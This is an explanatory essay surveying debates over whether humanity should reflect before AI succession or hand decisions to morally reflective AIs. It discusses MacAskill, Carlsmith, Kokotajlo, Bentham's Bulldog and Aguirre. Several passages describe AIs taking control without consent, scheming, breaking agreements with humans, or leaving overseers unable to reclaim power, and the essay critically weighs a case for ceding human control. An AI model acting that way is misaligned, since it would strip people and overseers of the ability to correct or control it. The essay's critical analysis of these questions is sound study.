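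MacAskill has since developed a less rigid proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he complains that almost no one has described a good future after superintelligence. He uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate condition from which society can steer itself towards something good without having settled in advance what that is. He compares it to the US Constitutional Convention, which agreed on how to make decisions and left most of them for later. *why viatopia is important*, an EA Forum post, describes how we might reach such a condition in small steps. A global constitutional convention could extend itself repeatedly as its members discovered more that they ought to consider.

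This answers Stocker's complaint that there is no route, since nobody has to agree to ten thousand years at the start. But the pause could end at any renewal. If the convention needs renewing every 25 years and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, it has a 54% chance of lasting three centuries (12 renewals) and about one chance in 800 million of lasting ten thousand years (400 renewals). A pause that is easy to leave will therefore probably be short, but making it harder to leave might make it permanent. Given Hanson's fears, a pause of a few centuries that people keep choosing to renew seems safer than a ten-thousand-year pause they can't end.

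Stocker ends by asking why anyone would want to stop if humanity really could spend ten thousand years on philosophy together. In the option-value example, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.96 units of value. If another century of reflection would lose 2 units, it is worthwhile only if it makes the verdict at least 2.1 percentage points more reliable. But no one can check the verdict against the right answer, so people would have to judge its reliability by indirect signs, such as a long period without new arguments. An exhausted or intimidated society would also stop producing new arguments.

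### Who should do the reflecting

MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people working on these questions. Adding people can make a group's verdict much more reliable. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. But people who grow up in the same society make the same mistakes. A million ancient Greeks who all took slavery for granted would have judged it no more reliably than Aristotle did.

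The people carrying out the long reflection would have blind spots too. Stocker asks what would happen if humanity could reach that stage only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. Its philosophers might find this as hard to condemn as Aristotle found slavery, because their way of life would depend on it. It would help if some participants lived very differently from the rest and were free to say unwelcome things.

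MacAskill also allows that the participants might enhance their intelligence. Forbidding this altogether would be odd, since we want the best possible answer. But posthumans have an interest in saying that humans should become posthuman, and unenhanced humans have an interest in saying they shouldn't. One solution is to let both groups reflect and compare their conclusions. If thoughtful unenhanced people hear the posthumans' reasons for favouring succession and agree, that is much better evidence than either group's opinion alone.

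Any conscious machines that already exist should take part for the same reason, and because the outcome affects them. They could tell us things about their lives that would be hard to learn from outside. Whether they should also do our reflecting for us is a separate question.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argues that any group of thinkers is likely to go wrong in a long argument that nobody checks against experience, because each step may contain an error. If each step is 99% reliable and one bad step makes the conclusion wrong, an argument of 42 steps is right less than 66% of the time, which is too unreliable to change the choice in the original example. The reader concludes that we should expand into space while we reflect. For succession, a cautious version of this would be to raise a few artificial people and live beside them for several generations to see how they and their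 neighbours get on. Even a small experiment would be a commitment, because we would owe these people decent lives however it turned out.

### Whether thoughtful people would agree

In 2018, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He has since become more doubtful, and in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that widespread agreement on what is best is unlikely even under good conditions.

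People with different moral views seem to agree on a lot today, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is partly because nobody has reflected much. In the same way, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. We also agree about things like health because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy, a person who values only pleasure may want to become a mind in constant bliss, while a person who values getting what one wants may find that life nearly worthless. Technology would then let both change their own minds to fit their values, and they would drift further apart.

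If there are objective moral truths, careful people are more likely to find them, but may not act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the truth would strike most people as strange. They imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would stop giving their partner's interests any special weight. Most people would buy the present anyway. Likewise, a father might predict that ten thousand years of thought would make him impartial between his descendants and some happier machines, and see this as a good reason not to listen to his future self. He isn't making a mistake if he is entitled to be partial to his family.

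If there are no objective moral truths, people's moral views are less likely to converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of mind produces them most efficiently. Suppose fully describing the best future requires answering ten such questions, and two people have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is about 11%.

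This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to settle on the same ideal future, but a weaker one against reflecting before succession, because people can agree about which futures are terrible without agreeing about which is best. A hedonist and a lover of art would both reject successors who feel nothing but pain. In the option-value example, all the benefit of reflection came from avoiding bad successors, so reflection could provide much of its benefit even if our descendants never agreed on the ideal ones.

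### Asking what a wiser self would want

People who don't believe in objective moral truths often say that what is valuable for you is whatever you would value if you knew all the facts and had thought everything through. If so, the long reflection is a way for humanity to become this idealised version of itself. Joe Carlsmith finds this view attractive but thinks its supporters expect too much of it.

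The view works best for mistakes about facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop worrying about its happiness, so it seems fair to say that he was wrong by his own standards.

Other cases are much harder. Carlsmith imagines a giant version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery that bounces light between tiny mirrors. The giant can't explain what is good about this, except that it is a bit like happiness and perhaps like abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether the machinery is conscious, the closest short answer is no. The giant says it would be a ridiculous mistake to choose a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead. He may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have turned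 into an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith.

To decide whether to trust the giant, we need to know whether he reflected in the right way. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles which way is right. A novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists could be giving them an insight or brainwashing them, and those who have read it will say it was an insight. We might use the method of reflection we favour now, but people are often torn between methods, and the one they favour may be a mistake. Defining the right method as the one our idealised selves would choose is circular, like a committee using the best voting system to choose its voting system.

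The long reflection could easily produce the giant. After ten thousand years, its wisest participants might announce that humanity should make way for the mirrors, and ordinary people would have to decide whether to believe them. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as we choose to give them, and that at some point we have to decide for ourselves what to care about.

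According to *For A Deep Reflection*, the case for reflecting doesn't depend on objective moral truth. Someone who wants to make the universe beautiful should plan carefully even if beauty isn't objective. That is true, but a planner who already knows what she finds beautiful has most of the answer. The option-value example assumed that a verdict for or against succession could be right or wrong. If there are no moral facts, that assumption makes sense only for the parts of the question that depend on other facts or on values people already hold firmly.

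Reflection could still help with large parts of the choice. A successionist and a critic would both want to know whether the machines are conscious, whether they suffer, and whether the last humans would despair. A perfect test for consciousness would greatly improve the choice even if nobody learned anything about ethics. Reflection can also show people that their own views conflict. But it can't help much with someone who knows all this and simply wants there to be humans.

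### Dividing the future instead of agreeing

Stocker suspects that there is no single answer. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good ways of life can be incompatible. For example, no city could have fully combined the broad political participation prized in Athens with the discipline prized in Sparta. Perhaps a human future and a machine future are both worth having, and we could not rank them however long we reflected.

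MacAskill said in 2018 that people might end the reflection with a compromise and devote different parts of civilisation to different values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Moorhouse put more hope in such bargains than in agreement. Like the commenter under Panickssery's post, they suggest dividing up space. A majority who want an ordinary good life could have the Milky Way, and a minority who want as much happiness as possible could have every other galaxy we can reach. The bargain works because the groups want different things, so each gives up what it values least.

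*better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* applies the idea to succession. It contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures are recognisably human in their values, with Faggella's hope for a worthy successor, and suggests that the two sides might be able to trade. On the face of it they are well placed to bargain, because a person who loves human life mostly wants it to continue somewhere, while a successionist mostly wants the successors to have plenty of room.

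Such bargains depend on conditions that may not hold. If a handful of people hold all the power, they don't have to bargain with everyone else. A majority could also ban successors everywhere, including in galaxies it will never use. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. Someone who didn't care about machines could threaten to create billions of miserable ones unless those who did care handed over their share. Carrying out a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

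Faggella's view is also harder to satisfy by dividing up territory than it seems. His worthy successor would determine the future of life, and people who want humanity to last will not want anyone else to decide whether it does. Even if they agreed to give the successors nearly all the stars, they and Faggella could still disagree about who should have the final say over Earth.

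## Giving machines the decisions while humans live on

Humans could lose the final say over Earth without anybody dying. After such a handoff, people would still marry, have children and make music, but AIs would have taken over humanity's role in deciding the future's direction.

The handover may be hard to notice. In *Types of handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over trust when they let AIs become able to take over the world if the AIs choose to. In one of his examples, a human committee has formal authority over an army of superintelligences. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, so it now approves everything. One reader adds that a president who makes all his own decisions, but bases them on an AI's briefings, may have handed over much the same thing.

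### The case for a handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that we should aim for this future. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote it as a personal guest post for Forethought's newsletter. He gives three reasons to think AIs could make better decisions than humans.

One reason is virtue, because he sees less of a limit to how good AIs could become. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, while designers can try to make AIs honest and compassionate. He would probably prefer the decisions of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. Another reason is competence, since a civilisation that spreads through space may have to stop rivals from wasting its resources on competition, or small groups from threatening whole galaxies. The last is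 speed, since very rapid technological change could require decisions faster than any human can make them.

There is little evidence so far that AIs are virtuous. An AI gives up nothing by being kind in conversation, whereas we judge presidents by how they behave when they could gain from behaving badly. The argument from speed is better, but it supports letting AIs handle emergencies, not letting them decide the fate of distant galaxies that nobody will reach for a very long time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a narrower aim, in which AIs deal with urgent risks but keep options open and leave humans in control in the longer run. Adelstein could answer that early decisions about institutions may determine what happens to the galaxies later.

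He doesn't want to hand power to just any AI, and sets six conditions:

1. Alignment: we have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, for example because they behave well when they could get away with misbehaving.
2. Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that no human holds, and change their minds for good reasons.
3. No lock-in: they are willing to let their values change.
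4. Coherence: their preferences are stable, unlike those of current AIs.
5. Intelligence: they are far cleverer than we are before they take over most decisions.
6. Testing: they have done well at something less important, such as running a company, and then in a period of deciding jointly with humans.

Humans could hand decisions to AIs gradually, as power passes from one generation to the next. They could also do it through a deal between rivals who each expect the AIs to agree with them. Such a deal looks fragile because at least one side will be disappointed when the AIs announce their conclusions.

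Bentham's Bulldog sees four broad possibilities for the far future. Humans could remain in charge forever, AIs could rule according to something like today's values, AIs could rule with values that no one steered, or, as he prefers, reflective AIs could decide how the future goes.

### How much depends on two guesses

Bentham's Bulldog argues for preferring it by comparing three worlds. In the optimal world, civilisation pursues the right values. In the compromise world, it follows a bargain among reasonable moral views. In the unguided world, as now, nobody optimises for any particular moral view. He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world, which would give the unguided world less than 1% of the value of the optimal one.

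He expects a successful handoff to produce the optimal world if there are objective moral facts, and the compromise world if there are none. Without a handoff, he expects the unguided world. If a failed handoff would leave nothing of value, the chance of success needed to justify the risk depends almost entirely on his two guesses.

| Value of each world compared with the next best | Compromise world | Unguided world | Chance of success needed if there are moral facts | Chance of success needed if there are none |
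|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| One half | 50 | 25 | 25% | 50% |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 81 | 81% | 90% |

If there are moral facts, the top row would justify handing over the world to AIs even if they had a 98% chance of ruining it. Adelstein doesn't recommend this. His conditions make sense because we can wait for safer AIs instead of choosing between a reckless handoff and none at all. But he also allows a handoff before we are sure of alignment if the alternative is worse, and by his figures the alternative will nearly always look worse.

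He supports the first guess with an example from population ethics. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion people at welfare 100 or 100 trillion people at welfare 1. On the total view, the smaller population has 1% of the larger one's value. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 60, the smaller population is worth 400 billion and the larger one minus 5,900 trillion. A planner who follows the wrong theory could therefore lose nearly all the possible value or do enormous harm.

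The same example shows that a single figure for the compromise world is misleading. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament in which 50% of seats go to the total view, 30% to a person-affecting view and 20% to a critical-level view. If each group used its share of resources as it liked, supporters of the total view would get at least half of what they could have hoped for, rather than less than a tenth. Supporters of the critical-level view would consider the result far worse than an empty universe. The groups could find a better bargain, but its value would still depend on which view was used to judge it.

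His second guess assumes that value keeps growing as civilisation uses more resources well. Someone who mainly wants living people and their grandchildren to flourish might get nearly all of that in the unguided world. That person has much less reason to gamble on a handoff than someone who wants as many happy minds as possible.

### Whether humans would be disenfranchised

Many people would oppose even a benevolent dictator, and they might oppose handing decisions to machines for the same reason. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings from decisions. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. If these minds had political rights, then under ordinary liberal principles they would make nearly all the decisions.

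That is hard to reject if the digital minds exist and are persons. But we could also avoid excluding them by not creating them, since a being that never exists can't be denied a vote. Adelstein would say that somebody will probably create them, and that even if only a few people do, nearly all minds will be digital.

A reader commenting on Forethought's site objects that whoever controls the AIs could manufacture voters. A company that made ten billion loyal copies of one AI would outvote all eight billion humans. Adelstein answers that he only wants to hand decisions to virtuous AIs, and that AIs under a company's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replies that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they had power, and then rewrite them.

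The post suggests building the AIs in an international project, or requiring the leading AIs of rival companies to agree on a plan while investigators check for collusion. Neither safeguard stops somebody from tampering with the AIs later. Making them impossible to alter would prevent this, but then nobody could repair them if they turned out to be faulty.

Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that having a democratic say matters only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that we don't let children vote, and that we wouldn't need to consult people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which treatments to develop. But children get the vote when they grow up, and a patient may refuse even an excellent treatment. He also compares handing decisions to machines to electing representatives, but voters can dismiss their representatives. People keep some control or gain it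 later in all these cases, so these comparisons don't show that it would be fine to give up control permanently.

Having a say in decisions seems to have some value of its own, at least in private life. Most of us think a woman should choose her own husband, even if a wise aunt would choose a better one for her. This reasoning applies less obviously to the government of a galaxy. Another reader of the post distinguishes control over one's own life from power over society's biggest questions, which most people already lack, and thinks people might live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do today. If so, each person might lose little in a handoff that left private life alone. Humans as a group would still lose something, because at present enough of them acting together can change their government.

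Adelstein argues that even if a democratic say matters for its own sake, the stakes are too high for it to decide the question. At least billions of beings could benefit for every human who lost influence, and it would be worth disenfranchising one person to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent. But the people on that continent already exist, while many of the billions would exist only because the AIs created them. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of these created beings is no reason to disenfranchise anyone. The comparison works much better for digital minds that will exist anyway and that humans would mistreat.

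He also offers a compromise where humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the cosmos. The Sun is only one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, but he thinks most people care little about the others unless something terrible happens there. He admits that the AIs' idea of the best future might horrify people. If the AIs filled the galaxy with lives barely worth living, people who had agreed to the compromise might regret it.

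### Telling whether an AI reasons well about ethics

Nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check an AI against, whereas a chess program can be tested by whether it wins. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that it is possible, at least in principle, to build AIs that get the big moral questions right. He places current AIs above most undergraduates in philosophy and below doctoral students.

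He suggests that human philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the graders' favourite conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Few philosophers could have written Parfit's books, for example, but many can tell how good they are.

Philosophers who agree that Parfit was brilliant still disagree about whether he was right. Bentham's Bulldog grants that an ideal Kantian might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian, in which case grading could produce ever more skilful philosophers who never agree. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein on a podcast, was also sceptical that AIs evaluating AIs would work as well as it needs to, according to Forethought's summary.

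The researcher Carl Shulman proposes another plan, in which developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test these systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematical problems, and then put moral questions to the best performers. This could expose an AI that reasons badly, but not one that starts from the wrong values. Two AIs could be equally good at predicting elections even if one values only pleasure and the other also values knowledge. Adelstein acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough without the right intuitions.

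Agreement between the AIs would be some evidence that they were right, but weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing. One reader doubts that an AI that has no body and doesn't risk extinction could appreciate what is at stake in a moral choice. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar worry, that an AI that feels no pleasure or pain might not see why they matter. He replies that AIs will probably pick up human intuitions from our writing, and that if consciousness is necessary, we should give the job to conscious AIs.

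As a more modest fallback, he expects that AIs only somewhat better than the best human philosophers would still govern more sensibly than we do. That may be true, but he accepts that most of the possible value would probably be lost. So the enormous benefits in the top row of the table depend on AIs finding moral truths that philosophers have not, which would be the hardest part to verify.

### If the moral truth is alien

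AIs might pass every test and then report that morality requires something nobody wants. A mother may love her son without caring about whatever turns out to be morally best. If an AI proved that the universe would be better if someone else had her son's resources, she might believe it and still refuse to give them up.

Bentham's Bulldog compares this to a man about to drink a liquid he doesn't know is poisoned. The man has reason not to drink, because he wouldn't want to if he knew about the poison. In the same way, if we would care about the moral facts after thinking more carefully, we have reason to follow them now. One reader posted an AI-written critique with a good reply. Learning about the poison helps the man stay alive, which he already wants, whereas moral reflection might change what he ultimately wants. The mother isn't making a mistake about how to help her son.

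Adelstein also says that few people believe in objective moral facts without caring about them. But most people care about morality without always putting it first. As he observes, people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. This supports his claim that humans would ignore good moral advice, but it also suggests that many wouldn't knowingly agree to a ruler who enforced that advice.

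Another reader asks why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that contradicts them. If the AI discovered that our values were wrong, it might have a reason to take control without our consent. The first two conditions conflict if alignment means sharing our values, but not if it means only being honest and not scheming, because such an AI could tell us we were wrong and accept our refusal to give it control.

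An honest, obedient AI might still be a poor choice of ruler. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity hiring a chief executive. A candidate might never lie to the board and always obey its orders, but have such different values that she would take the charity in a direction the board never wanted. The more alien an AI's morality is, the more we have to rely on the separate claim that its morality is correct.

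### Whether the only choices are lock-in and drift

Bentham's Bulldog also answers people who fear an alien future. Keeping values roughly the same over long periods, he says, would mean locking them in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced theirs on every later society. If we let values drift, the future will be alien to us anyway, and careful reflection is a better guide than whichever values happen to spread fastest.

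He considers the reply that we could lock in our most important values and let the others drift. He thinks this amounts to the compromise over space, with something like human values near Earth and reflective AIs making the biggest decisions elsewhere. But we could lock in some values everywhere. A rule against torture could apply in every galaxy while leaving people free to disagree about art, religion and how many children to have. The danger is that we would choose the wrong rule, as the Egyptians surely would have. A constitution that is difficult but possible to amend reduces this danger.

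Values can also drift a little or a lot, and the commenter Rohin pointed out that later humans would probably still feel pain and empathy as we do. So although human values will change even if humans stay in charge, handing the decisions to machines could change them more.

People who want to avoid both lock-in and blind drift could have AIs work on moral questions without giving them power. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Adelstein argues that something like a long reflection needn't take very long once AIs can do the thinking. If so, much less would be lost by waiting. Humans could hear the AIs' best arguments before deciding whether to let them rule.

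He objects that humans would ignore the most important advice, since the errors we haven't corrected tend to be the ones we least want to correct. His main example is wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings, though most people have never considered whether their suffering matters. He compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a complete beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the beginner and Carlsen share a goal, which is to win. An architect knows far more about buildings than her client, and the client may still reject a house he doesn't want to live in. The chess comparison is much stronger where the veto harms others, such as animals or digital minds that have no say.

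### Depending on the AIs' goodwill

After a handoff, humans would keep the solar system only as long as the AIs let them. If the chance that the AIs break the agreement were 0.1% per century, humans would have a 99% chance of keeping the solar system for a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of keeping it for a million. The risk might fall as the AIs proved reliable, but it would have to fall a long way for humans to have a good chance of keeping the solar system for a million years.

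The third condition makes such a promise harder to trust. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to keep revising their values, but humans need them never to decide to put the solar system to another use. He could say that virtuous AIs would keep their promises, but to guarantee it he would have to lock in at least one value.

He suggests that an early handoff should be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take back control. Forethought's podcast summary mentions the alternative of binding ourselves so that we couldn't reverse the decision. Reversibility is safer, but it protects us only from some failures. A well-meaning AI that had made a mistake might obey a vote to remove it, but a hostile AI that controlled the courts and power stations would not.

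The AIs might also return power voluntarily. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* treats this as likely enough that we shouldn't dismantle human institutions in the meantime. A commenter answers that institutions can remain in place while the people in them forget how to govern. Officials who only review an AI's proposals don't practise making plans or deciding under pressure, and their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost those skills. If the AIs governed well, nothing would expose the loss, and training humans to do the same work would look like a waste of money. To remain able to take power back, people would have to keep making some important decisions themselves, even when an AI would decide better.

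### Aguirre's case for tools

Aguirre would rather not build anything that could take over in this way. He proposes AI tools that never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. For example, medical researchers could use a superhuman program that predicts protein shapes, without any AI deciding what to research. Engineers could also join several limited programs into a more capable system whose workings people can follow.

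These tools would have to stay under "meaningful human control", which for Aguirre means that humans make the key decisions and autonomous systems come with guarantees. A guarantee consists of an estimate of how likely something is to happen and a reason to believe that estimate. Engineers already provide such guarantees in other safety-critical fields. Aguirre hopes mathematicians and AI tools will eventually be able to prove some properties of an AI, such as that a human can always shut it down.

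To enforce the limits, Aguirre proposes an initial cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on the total computation behind an AI's output, and a cap of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on running it. Developers of systems that combine all three traits would be liable for any harm they caused, even without proof of carelessness. Developers would also need a licence before building the riskiest systems. In May 2026, he was still arguing for tools in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an interview about a newer series of essays that also calls for international cooperation and limits on access.

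Aguirre concedes that the caps will become harder to maintain as computers improve. If the cost of computing halves every two years, breaking the same cap will cost 1/32 as much after ten years. He presents his plan as a way to gain time and control, not as a permanent solution.

He argues that waiting is much safer than rushing, because almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits of advanced AI if it comes later. The exceptions are the people who die before it arrives. About 60 million people die each year, so if the caps delayed a cure for ageing by ten years, it could come too late for as many as 600 million people. That would be a serious loss, especially on a person-affecting view. But a 10% risk of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile if it removed that risk.

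In the last chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that even if superhuman AIs treated us well, we would be "spoiled children", because machines would think, plan, decide and create for us. The worry is fair for a civilisation that stopped doing anything for itself, but it applies less to people who still raised families, wrote songs and ran their own towns, as they could under Adelstein's compromise.

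Adelstein's best objection to tools is that they leave humans free to keep making the same moral mistakes with greater power. A farmer with better tools might raise more animals in misery. Aguirre's limits would reduce one such danger, since a world with fewer humanlike AIs would have fewer digital minds to mistreat, but the limits would not help the farm animals.

Aguirre and Adelstein disagree less about the distant future than their titles suggest. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day decide to let machines run the world, if we can convince ourselves that they would do it better and treat us well. Adelstein first wants strong evidence of alignment and a long record of good decisions, and nobody has yet built an AI that meets his six conditions. They differ most about what to do in the meantime. Adelstein is wary of efforts to prevent a handoff now, because they make it less likely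 that one will ever happen. Aguirre wants to rule one out until humanity as a whole has discussed it.
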